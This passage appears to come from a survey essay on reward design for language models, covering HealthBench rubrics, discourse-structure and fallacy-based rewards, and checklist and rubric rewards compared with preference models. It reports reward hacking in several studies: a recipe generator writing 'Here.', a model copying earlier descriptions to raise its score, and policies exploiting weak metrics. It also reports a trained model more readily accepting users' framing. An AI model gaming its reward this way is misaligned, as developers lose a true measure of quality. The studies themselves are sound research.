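The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time, but the marked errors show what a developer could still improve. GPT-4's answers, like the human ones, were mostly factual and relevant but often left out important information and gave poor references, including invented web links.

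The experts did not agree very closely in their overall preferences. On the roughly 15% of questions that several experts judged, alpha averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. With only about fifteen questions per field, the extremes may be partly due to chance.

Missing information was also hard to detect automatically. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a language model to label each sentence as complete or incomplete and to explain why. In a test on about fifty answers, the model picked exactly the sentences the experts had marked 37% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5 without this training. The task is hard partly because an omission doesn't naturally belong to any one sentence, so a program can identify the right gap but assign it to the wrong sentence.

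The researchers then had a second model rewrite answers using this feedback. On one set of Reddit questions, an automatic checker found errors in 23% of the original answers and 3.8% of the rewritten ones. When the researchers instead told the second model only to make the answers more complete and accurate, the share fell to 6.1%. That instruction, which requires no scorer, therefore achieved most of the benefit.

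### Checking criteria one at a time

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies separate criteria on a much larger scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the most points an answer could earn.

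Suppose the coffee question had three criteria: says that the evidence comes from observing people's habits (+6), mentions that coffee drinkers may be healthier to begin with (+4), and recommends a particular amount without asking about the person's health (−5). B would get 10 out of 10. A would get −5 out of 10, and a reader could see from the list that it met only the third criterion.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed 60,896 physician judgments of whether answers met 34 shared criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two randomly drawn labels would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Most cases had two graders, so alpha is roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36. That is the same as the average for overall preference in Sachdeva and colleagues' study and lower than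 the agreement in any field Xu and colleagues could measure. The tasks differ, but splitting an answer into criteria doesn't guarantee better agreement.

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual judge, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% in both cases. The model's macro F1 was 0.71, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

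Physicians disagreed least about criteria on hedging (19.2% of cases) and most about whether an answer asked for missing context (30.0%). They disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information, compared with 13.4% when the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Physicians can apparently agree on how to handle an open medical question, which is encouraging for scoring caution, but they have more trouble when they must guess who is asking. Better-written test questions could reduce some of this disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of its variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the rest was carelessness.

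Criteria can also miss serious mistakes. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted one error at a time into answers by OpenAI's o3. The thirteen types of error included overconfidence, overgeneralization, invented evidence and wrong doses. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers on HealthBench, and ties were the most common outcome. Counting ties as half, the chance that the original would score higher was 0.60, where 0.5 means the scores did not distinguish the two.

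This happens because a criterion covers only what its writer thought of. B would keep its perfect score if it added that coffee cures liver disease, since none of its three criteria mentions the liver. Criteria written for a particular question did better than general ones (0.61 against 0.54), but mainly when they named the fact that the error changed. Physicians can list what a good answer should include much more easily than they can list every mistake an answer might contain.

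Farrow and colleagues tried two fixes. Adding a criterion for each error type caught 91% of invented evidence, but the judge also flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. Searching the web for each claim caught about 78% of the planted errors that had left the score unchanged. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, though some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals.

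Scoring answers on separate criteria shows what to fix better than judging overall preference does. The evidence doesn't show that scoring on separate criteria is more reliable, and an answer with a high score can still contain a dangerous error.

### Why training asks more of a score

An evaluation usually compares averages. If a scorer's random error is typically 10 points per answer, the error in an average over 1,000 answers is typically about 0.3 points, so the scorer can easily separate two models whose true quality differs by 2 points.

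Training works on individual answers and favors those with the highest scores. If a policy writes 16 equally good answers to a question, the highest score will be about 18 points too high on average. Random errors would mostly slow training. But if the scorer tends to overrate long answers, the highest-scoring answers will tend to be long, and the policy will learn to write more long answers. The same bias might hardly matter when comparing two models whose answers are equally long.

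Training also changes the answers being scored. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of ranked answers, while in training it scores only what the current policy writes. High accuracy on the fixed set can therefore be misleading. In experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a poor guide to which reward model would train the better language model, and the correlation was negative. Accuracy on examples from the training set was a better guide.

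Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A scorer that gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly, but so small a gap does little to train the policy toward the good one unless the training method rescales the scores.

Even when a score is used only for evaluation, a developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best HealthBench result is selecting partly for the judge's mistakes. But choosing among twenty finished models is a much weaker search than adjusting a model's weights over thousands of training steps, so a flawed criterion can remain useful for longer in evaluation than in training.

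## Rewards built from discourse and argument theory

Several teams have used discourse structure or argument quality as a reward, although a score has to meet a higher standard for training than for evaluation. In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) rewarded a recipe generator for putting its sentences in the order of a human recipe. Without a second objective to keep its language normal, the generator learned to write incoherent recipes that got high rewards. For chili grits, it wrote only "Here." Later teams started from much better language models but still needed a score that a policy couldn't raise so easily.

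### Two rewards for structure

Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Align to Structure*, trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, to write better-organized essays. Their method, Structural Alignment, offers two rewards.

The surface reward comes from an LLM judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. The judge scores an essay from 0 to 5 on flow (whether ideas progress logically), organization (whether the essay moves from general to specific and each part supports the main point) and balance (whether important ideas get enough emphasis). The reward is the average of the three scores.

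The graph reward is based on RST discourse trees:

1. Split the essay into segments of about 400 to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most the parser can handle, and parse each segment into a tree.
2. Count the motifs, which are small patterns of relations that recur across trees. In one tree for answer B to the coffee question ("Probably a little..."), a Concession sits inside an Evidence relation, and a combination like that could be a motif.
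3. Give the counts and the text to a classifier that has learned to tell human writing from machine writing. The more human the essay looks to the classifier, the higher the reward.
4. Pay extra for tokens in motifs that are distinctive of human writing.

Step 4 helps with long texts. A single reward at the end of a 1,000-token essay gives the training algorithm little information about which parts earned it. Kim and colleagues therefore give each token in a human-typical motif a reward of 1/(2n), where n is the number of tokens in the motif, so a whole motif earns 0.5. In their illustration, two motifs earn a total of 1.0, while the classifier's score is 0.85. A long essay can contain many motifs, so these bonuses could easily outweigh the classifier's score for the whole essay.

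The reward also shrinks if an essay is too short:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − α × share of the requested length that is missing)

With α = 1, an essay of 600 tokens instead of 1,000 keeps 60% of its reward. Essays that are too long lose nothing.

### How the essays and summaries changed

The researchers trained on 26,013 essay prompts from an English exam, a collection of persuasive essays and a Reddit debating forum. They compared their models with the original Qwen2 and with a version trained using an OpenAssistant reward model, which had learned from human preferences. GPT-4o judged essays on 1,000 test prompts and favored the structurally trained models over both. The graph reward worked better than the other structural reward, and training with one and then the other improved the essays only slightly more.

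The models also summarized long US government reports. In the table, ROUGE-1 counts the single words a summary shares with an expert's summary, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L counts longer shared sequences.

| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.21 | 20.13 | 50.39 |
| Preference reward | 53.25 | 20.25 | 50.47 |
| Surface reward | 55.45 | 21.43 | 52.30 |
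| Graph reward | 55.86 | 21.72 | 52.81 |

Neither structural reward was designed for summaries, so the gain of two to three points in ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L is some evidence that the training transfers. Part of the gain may come from the length penalty, since a model that writes as much as requested has more chances to match a 553-word reference. ROUGE wouldn't detect a wrong figure in an otherwise similar sentence.

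The preference-trained version is a weak baseline. Its reward model appears to be the older DeBERTa model that both Zhou and colleagues and Fein and colleagues tested for bias against hedges. A newer reward model might do better, although *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 of them and found that they still judge long texts poorly. The comparison shows that structural rewards can beat one old preference reward, but not that they beat preference rewards in general.

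No person compared the essays. For the surface reward, one language model set the reward and another graded the result. Language models often agree with each other more than with people. This objection is weaker for the graph reward because no LLM judge helped set it.

Kim and colleagues checked the surface scores against experts' grades for high school essays. The correlations ranged from 0.37 for purpose to 0.47 for coherence. A correlation of 0.47 means that the scores account for about 22% of the variation in the grades. Even a formula fitted to combine the scores was typically off by 0.88 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers considered this good enough for training, but a policy could still raise its score in many ways that a teacher wouldn't reward. They didn't repeat the check for the graph reward. Instead, they relied on earlier work that had validated the method for detecting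 machine-written text, which is a different task from grading.

With the surface reward, the policy used more connectives, such as "therefore" and "moreover", and more headings, such as "Claim 1" and "Conclusion". These help readers if the argument is logical, but a policy can add "therefore" without adding a reason. One prompt asked for an essay against the claim that there is no universal right or wrong. A 1,000-token sample from the trained models calls John Stuart Mill a leading relativist, although Mill judged actions by a single standard, their effect on happiness. A shorter sample concludes that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective", which concedes the claim it was supposed to oppose. Neither reward checks facts, so the mistake about Mill isn't surprising. The concession is more troubling because it is a failure of organization, which the rewards were meant to improve.

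The two rewards' scores for the same essays hardly correlated. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the rewards complement each other, and they may be right. But two good measures of an essay's organization should correlate at least a little, so at least one may be measuring something else.

The graph reward is more likely to be at fault, because people write muddled essays as well as clear ones. The classifier's training data also included 5,000 essays by the original Qwen2-1.5B as examples of machine writing. Since the classifier uses the words as well as the motifs, the policy could raise its reward partly by dropping its old phrases. Human discourse structure also varies by genre. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that people's Yelp reviews contained more Temporal and Evaluation relations than machine-written ones, which had more Background relations. So a policy that learns to structure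 text like human essayists won't necessarily write a better answer about coffee.

The graph reward increased the share of human-typical motifs, as intended, for about 50 updates before the share leveled off. Under ordinary preference training, the share slowly fell.

### Training against fallacies

A developer can also train a model to avoid bad arguments. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) started with 1,968 arguments of 5 to 20 words, each for or against a position. They had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts to each argument, giving it a definition and examples of the fallacy to commit. The counterparts covered 13 types of fallacy, in about the same proportions as a collection of fallacies from the web. The most common, at 18%, was faulty generalization, which is closely related to the overgeneralization that Peters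 and Chin-Yee measured in summaries.

Here is an invented pair on whether offices should provide free coffee:

- **Sound:** "Free coffee is a cheap benefit that many employees would use."
- **Faulty generalization:** "My boss works faster after coffee, so free coffee makes every office productive."

Ordinary preference methods would learn from this pair that the sound argument is better, but not what is wrong with the other one. Fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO) adds a small classifier to the model's last layer, which must name the fallacy or recognize that there is none. The full loss is

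L = L_preference + λ × L_classification

L_classification = −w₀ log P(no fallacy | sound argument) − w_k log P(type k | fallacious argument)

Here λ sets the importance of the classification loss, and w_k is the share of fallacy type k in the data. The weight for sound arguments, w₀, equals the smallest of these shares. If the classifier gives the correct type a probability of 0.5, the second term is 0.12 for faulty generalization but only 0.03 for a fallacy that makes up 5% of the data. The classifier's errors change the parameters of the underlying language model, which pushes it to represent different fallacies differently. The researchers hoped this would affect the model's writing.

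The table shows the percentage of arguments in which GPT-4 found a fallacy. CPO and KTO are variants of preference optimization, and FIPO adds its classification loss to CPO.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B, new set of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating sound arguments only | 34.5 | 32.5 | 58 |
| DPO | 31 | 33.75 | 61 |
| PPO | 26 | 29 | 52 |
| CPO | 28 | 30 | 63 |
| KTO | 27.75 | 27.75 | 44 |
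| FIPO | 17 | 19.5 | 45 |

On the original topics, FIPO clearly did best. For Llama-2, faulty generalizations fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7%, but all other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%. The model got better at avoiding the most common fallacy, which also had the largest weight. On 100 topics from another debate collection, the FIPO model made faulty generalizations 18% of the time, compared with 17% for the model trained only to imitate. KTO did about as well as FIPO overall on these topics. FIPO's advantage over ordinary preference methods may therefore be limited to arguments like those it was trained on.

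Human raters compared each method's arguments with those of the imitation-trained Llama-2. They rated FIPO's arguments better in 46% of comparisons and worse in 23%. They rated CPO's better slightly more often (50.3%) but worse in 40.3%, so the classification loss mostly reduced the number of clearly worse arguments.

The fallacy counts depend on GPT-4's labels, which a majority of crowd workers agreed with 95.5% of the time. But the workers only accepted or rejected GPT-4's labels rather than choosing their own, which makes agreement easier. When Mouchel and colleagues labeled 200 arguments themselves, they found more irrelevant arguments than GPT-4 did, and they found that GPT-4 often labeled false causality as faulty generalization.

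Every method in the table after the first row learned from the same fallacious pairs. The experiment suggests that telling a model which fallacy an argument commits can help. Because none of these methods learned from crowd preferences, the experiment can't show whether avoiding fallacies is a better target than matching those preferences.

Instructions also worked surprisingly well. Without this training, Llama-2 produced fallacies in 55% of its arguments on a set of 100 topics. Defining fallacies in the prompt and giving two examples reduced that to 21%. The same instructions reduced Mistral's rate from 38% to 18%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because the test sets differ, but prompting seems to achieve much of what the training does.

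### Making arguments more appropriate

Another quality in the Dagstuhl taxonomy is appropriateness, or language that suits the issue. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, used it to train a model that rewrites heated posts. Their reward combines the scores of two classifiers:

reward = α × similarity to the original + (1 − α) × appropriateness

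Annotators preferred the more appropriate rewrites even when these were less faithful to the original, which is awkward for a tool meant to help people express their own views.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to protect the author's meaning by having the model suggest separate edits. An edit passes if it keeps the sentence's meaning, doesn't make the sentence less fluent and resembles the edits people make. The reward combines the share of edits that pass with how appropriate the argument is with only those edits applied.

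The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and the test set had 225 inappropriate arguments. In the table, similarity is BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts and equals 1 for an exact copy.

| Version | Arguments made appropriate | Similarity to the original | Edits that pass all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 40% | 0.71 | 54% |
| Reward for appropriateness only | 90% | 0.33 | 32% |
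| Full reward | 42% | 0.74 | 67% |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 62% | 0.63 | 62% |

Rewarding appropriateness alone produced arguments that the classifier accepted but that had little to do with the originals. The full reward fixed this. It made barely more arguments appropriate than prompting did, but the edits were better. With only a prompt, GPT-5 made many more arguments appropriate, but it changed them more.

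Running the trained model on its own output for eleven rounds made about two thirds of the arguments appropriate, but their similarity to the originals fell by 0.24 because small edits added up. Three readers who compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality still ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time. Those readers had not written the arguments, and an author might object to the changes they liked. The researchers also warn that such a tool could be used for tone policing, which would suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing. They recommend letting the author accept or reject every edit.

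### A composite reward for scientific arguments

Combining several qualities doesn't guarantee that each one helps. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on tasks such as finding claims in grant abstracts and answering peer reviewers. The model writes out its reasoning before its answer, and the reward is

reward = (weighted sum of four scores) × gate

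The four scores measure whether the answer is correct, whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer and the source (faithfulness), whether the words of the reasoning can be traced to the source (attribution), and whether the format is right. For written replies to reviewers, "correct" means similar in wording to a human reply. The gate lowers the reward if the reasoning is too short or overlaps too little with the source. By the published formula, reasoning that shares nothing with the source still keeps up to half of the reward.

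The researchers retrained the 1-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one score each time. Performance fell sharply without the score for correct answers, but many results improved without the faithfulness score. Accuracy at finding claims rose from 84.75% to 99%, and ROUGE-L for replies to reviewers rose from 14.75 to 20.68.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suspect that the model exploited weak metrics when it no longer had to be faithful. That fits the results for deciding whether a sentence is evidence for a claim, a task where 98% of the examples have the same label. Accuracy there rose from 71% to 99.5% while F1 fell from 43 to 33, as if the model gave the common label almost every time. It fits claim detection less well, because F1 rose there, from 82 to 95. A simpler explanation is that the faithfulness score was noisy and pulled the policy away from correct answers. Human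 readers could help decide between these explanations, but all the results come from automatic metrics.

The reward also added little to what the same small model had already learned by imitating worked examples. Its ROUGE-L score for replies was 20.54 after imitation and 20.24 after reinforcement learning. The larger model improved at all four classification tasks during reinforcement learning.

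### Decisive moral arguments

Dagstuhl's definitions can also guide an LLM judge. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used them this way at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoping that a model trained to argue well about moral dilemmas would also judge them well. A larger model extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works, and a logic program checked that, as encoded, each dilemma had no action that satisfied both duties. The model being trained, a small Gemma 4 model, argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism.

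For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers and then judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments. It was instructed to consider all fifteen qualities when judging, but only its overall preference counted toward the reward. If it chose a different answer when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie.

The untrained model judged human arguments reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs of arguments from IBM's collection, it chose the one people had rated higher in 78.5% of the cases where it was consistent. Its accuracy was close to chance when people's ratings were similar and 93% when they were far apart.

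Training led the model to use "must" and "should" more often, partly because its answers grew longer, and to use "because" and "though" less often. The reward favored words of obligation more than any other feature the researchers measured. Training had a mixed effect on moral judgment.

| Test result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
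| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but not better at judging. It also accepted users' assumptions more often, and this increase also appeared when a larger model rescored the same answers. The researchers suggest that a policy trained to reach verdicts takes its premises from the most readily available source, usually the user's question, but they haven't tested this. If someone asked, "Since coffee protects the heart, how many cups should my father drink?", such a model might confidently name a number without questioning whether coffee protects the heart.

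With four examples in the prompt, the untrained model was even more consistent, changing its verdict only 2.1% of the time. It also sided with the storyteller less often (26.8%) but accepted the user's framing more often (29%).

The policy acted as its own judge, and a separate judge might have rewarded a different style, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding argument quality generally has this effect. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also didn't have people rate the trained model's arguments, so the arguments may have improved even though the verdicts didn't.

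### Small models and narrow tasks

These experiments show that a reward can change a quality researchers have defined, at least by their own measures. Policies used more human-like discourse patterns, committed fewer faulty generalizations and made more acceptable edits. It is much less clear that the results were better for readers.

| Experiment | Size of the trained model | Texts | Main evidence |
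|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | essays, report summaries | GPT-4o, ROUGE |
| Mouchel and colleagues | 7 billion | arguments of 5 to 20 words | GPT-4, crowd workers |
| Ziegenbein and colleagues | 8 billion | edits to online arguments | classifiers, three readers per study |
| Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona | 1 and 3 billion | papers, peer reviews, grant abstracts | automatic metrics |
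| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | 4.5 billion in effective use | moral dilemmas | benchmarks, mostly without human raters |

All these models are small by current standards, and none was trained to answer everyday questions like the one about coffee. A larger model may already avoid faults that a small one has to unlearn, as GPT-5's results from a prompt alone suggest. It may also be better at finding flaws in a reward. Only Kim and colleagues compared their reward with one learned from general human preferences, using an old reward model and no human readers.

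Two experiments from 2026 tie the reward more closely to accuracy. *READ More than What You See* trained a model to write audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. The training rewarded coherence with earlier descriptions only when the new description was accurate enough. The researchers also had to exclude repeated text from the coherence score, because otherwise the model copied earlier descriptions to raise its score.

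*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) has a model write arguments for and against a claim, then uses a formal method to weigh them. The reward depends on whether the resulting verdict is correct, so the model gets no reward just for writing arguments that sound good. This requires already knowing the right answer. The best available answer to the coffee question is a judgment about uncertain evidence, so a developer would need another way to check whether the arguments lead to it.

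## Itemized criteria compared with overall preference as a reward

To test whether separate criteria make a better reward than overall preference, researchers have to train similar models on each and compare them. Several teams have done this, or something close to it. Their criteria are mostly practical, such as answering every part of a request, and only some concern qualities like supporting detail, hedging or oversimplification.

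### Marking three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran an early test. They gave a small model, T5-large, factual questions together with passages containing the answers. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test marked three kinds of error in what it wrote:

- **Relevance:** irrelevant, repeated or incoherent material, judged for each stretch of text between commas, semicolons or full stops
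- **Factuality:** claims that are wrong or that the passages don't support, judged for each sentence
- **Completeness:** missing information, judged for the whole answer

The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error and added up the results:

reward = 0.3 × (sum of relevance verdicts) + 0.5 × (sum of factuality verdicts) + 0.3 × completeness score

A verdict is +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The policy receives each verdict at the end of the sentence or stretch of text it applies to, so the training signal shows where the error is.

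Suppose the passages for the coffee question report only cohort results. Answers A and B each have three stretches and two sentences, so B ("Probably a little...") scores 0.9 for relevance and 1.0 for factuality if it has no errors. If the factuality model marks A's "Coffee lowers your risk, so drink three cups a day" as unsupported, A's factuality total is 0. The factuality criterion can therefore catch an overclaim, and the completeness criterion comes close to covering the omissions that make an answer simplistic, but none of the three criteria covers hedging.

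For comparison, the same workers chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on their choices. Marking the errors in one answer to a question took a worker about six minutes, and so did comparing four answers with each other.

Two workers agreed on relevance for 83% of stretches, on factuality for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers. Wu and colleagues report that agreement on the pairwise choices was lower. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, but since about half of the stretches had a relevance error and three quarters of the answers were incomplete, corrected agreement would be roughly 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for completeness. Both are higher than the Dagstuhl experts' agreement on any quality of an argument.

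When workers compared answers to 200 test questions, they preferred the model trained on separate errors in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. That is 61 wins to 49, which could easily be due to chance. The result is still respectable because only the preference-trained model had trained on this kind of judgment. The difference in completeness was clearer (19.5% against 9.5%). Preference training reduced factual errors, but the model produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than before.

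However, the preference reward model picked the answer that workers preferred only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous. But the completeness pairs came from a formula that compared each answer's content with a worker's corrected version, and a formula is more consistent than people.

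### Changing the weights

A developer can change the behavior of such a model without collecting new judgments. Wu and colleagues varied only the weight on relevance, with these results on the test set, as scored by the reward models themselves:

| Relevance weight | Stretches without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Length compared with the middle setting |
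|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 111% |

The formula explains much of this. A correct but off-topic sentence without commas earns 0.5 for factuality minus the relevance weight, so adding one gains the policy 0.1 at the highest weight and 0.3 at the lowest. When the penalty for off-topic sentences is smaller, the policy copies more from the passages. The copied text is accurate and makes the answer more complete, but it's often irrelevant.

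Removing the relevance reward made answers about 75% longer. Removing the factuality reward made answers direct and often wrong. For example, one question was how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia. In the passage, $2 billion was the approximate total cost of the disaster, including compensation for victims, towing and scrapping. The model trained without the factuality reward gave the right number but presented it as the cost of raising the ship, leaving out what the total covered.

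The relevance model also had the most trouble judging background information. The twenty mistakes that the researchers examined all involved related material that the question hadn't strictly asked for. Linguistics students labeling sentence roles had the same trouble telling useful detail from padding.

### The general form of a rubric reward

Newer methods usually replace these error detectors with a list of yes-or-no criteria and an LLM judge. If g is 1 when the answer fits a criterion's description and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

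R = (sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

An answer earns credit for including good points and avoiding faults. The three criteria invented earlier for the coffee question were two points to include (+6 and +4) and one fault to avoid (−5). Answer B gets (6 + 4 + 5)/15 = 1, and answer A gets 0. "I don't know" gets 5/15, or about 0.33, because it avoids the fault.

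That free credit matters less in training than it seems to. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer avoids the fault, they all receive the same credit, so it cancels out.

### Checklists written for each request

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists more directly with modern reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, small models wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.

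The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each request. The 72B model scored both answers on every checklist item, and small programs helped check requirements such as including a certain word. The answer with the higher weighted average became the "chosen" one for direct preference optimization. The researchers also trained the same policy on choices made by two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the 72B model without a checklist.

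| Who chose the better answer | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well answers meet a request's specific requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. Checklists did best on both tests of requirements, but Skywork did better on both tests of general preference. The paper's title is therefore too broad. Part of Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval comes from longer answers, since adjusting for length cuts that lead from 8.6 points to 4.4.

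The checklist items come closest to completeness. On FollowBench, training with checklists helped most with "content" constraints, such as a requirement that a forecast of interest rates also consider inflation. Success on these rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training on Skywork's choices lowered it to 52.8%. Ignoring such a constraint is a form of oversimplification. But a checklist drawn from a request will require a caveat about the evidence only if the user asked for one or the model writing the list added that requirement.

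### Rubrics based on reference answers

In specialist fields, a reference answer can supply criteria that the request doesn't mention. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI models to turn reference answers to about 40,000 medical and scientific questions into rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria each. Some of the criteria call for something close to supporting detail. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic, the rubric requires the formula, the steps of the calculation, and the reason for giving only part of the calculated dose at first.

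Qwen2.5-7B was the model being trained, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10 usually worked better than the weighted formula. The most successful version of this method is therefore only partly itemized. Compared with the same judge scoring without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

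The larger gain, on HealthBench, overstates the method's benefit because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was again the judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of improvement. Neither result shows that rubrics work better than crowd preference as a reward, since Gunjal and colleagues didn't train a model on a preference-based reward.

### Learning the criteria from preferences

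Several teams have since used preference data to determine the criteria. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained one model to write rubrics and another to use those rubrics to choose between two answers. Both models receive a reward when the choice matches the preference label, and they take turns training so that each learns while the other stays fixed.

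Training the same 7B policy on the resulting choices gave scores of 57.8 on Arena-Hard and 47.1 on AlpacaEval, higher than with either Skywork or the checklists. The InFoBench score was 83.7, about the same as with the checklists. So learning from preferences removed the checklists' disadvantage on tests of general preference, as expected if those tests reward the same qualities as preference data.

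One of these rubrics, for a question about whether a thumb war is violent, requires the answer to support its conclusions with "logical reasoning or evidence" and to acknowledge several perspectives. The first criterion resembles supporting detail, and the second resembles the differentiation part of integrative complexity. But an answer could meet the first criterion with invented evidence, like the made-up coffee trial.

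*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generation. A model writes criteria to explain why people preferred one image to another, and a second step discards any that fail to reproduce the original choice. Criteria that accurately describe a bias still pass this test. For example, if raters of chatbot answers like citations even when the citations are irrelevant, "includes more citations" would pass the same test.

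Criteria that researchers select for predicting preferences mostly restate those preferences in words. This can still be useful, because a developer can read "includes more citations" and replace it with "cites sources that support the claim". Checklists and rubrics based on requests or reference answers depend less on preference labels, but they aren't fully independent of preferences, since developers usually train the models that write and apply them partly on human preferences.

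### Starting from written principles

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined written principles with preference data. Experts drafted general principles for judging answers, and a search program added, deleted and changed them to match about 2,000 human preference labels more closely. To compare two answers, an LLM judge lists the important differences between them, writes criteria about those differences, and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2.

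The researchers then trained the same policy on the same data with either this rubric reward or an ordinary reward model. The average over five tests was 71.3 with the rubrics and 68.4 with the reward model. Almost all of the gain came from two tests. The rubrics raised the score on JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model judges writing, from 43.8 to 54.4, and the score on IFScale, which tests how well it follows instructions, from 54.8 to 59.0. The differences on the other three tests were small and nearly canceled out.

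Jia and colleagues also noticed that the rubric-trained model took clearer positions instead of hedging, which they regard as an improvement. That may be true when somebody asks for an opinion about a film, but for the coffee question it could mean moving from B toward A. Jia and colleagues didn't measure whether the model's confidence matched the evidence.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave. Their method has five steps:

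1. Claude Opus 4.7 turns the constitution into 329 criteria, each covering one behavior. Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, for example, are separate items.
2. The model to be trained scores a set of candidate answers on the 89 criteria that matter most for the experiment.
3. The same model ranks the answers overall, using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers fit the weights that best predict its rankings.
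4. They change any weights they disagree with.
5. They fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

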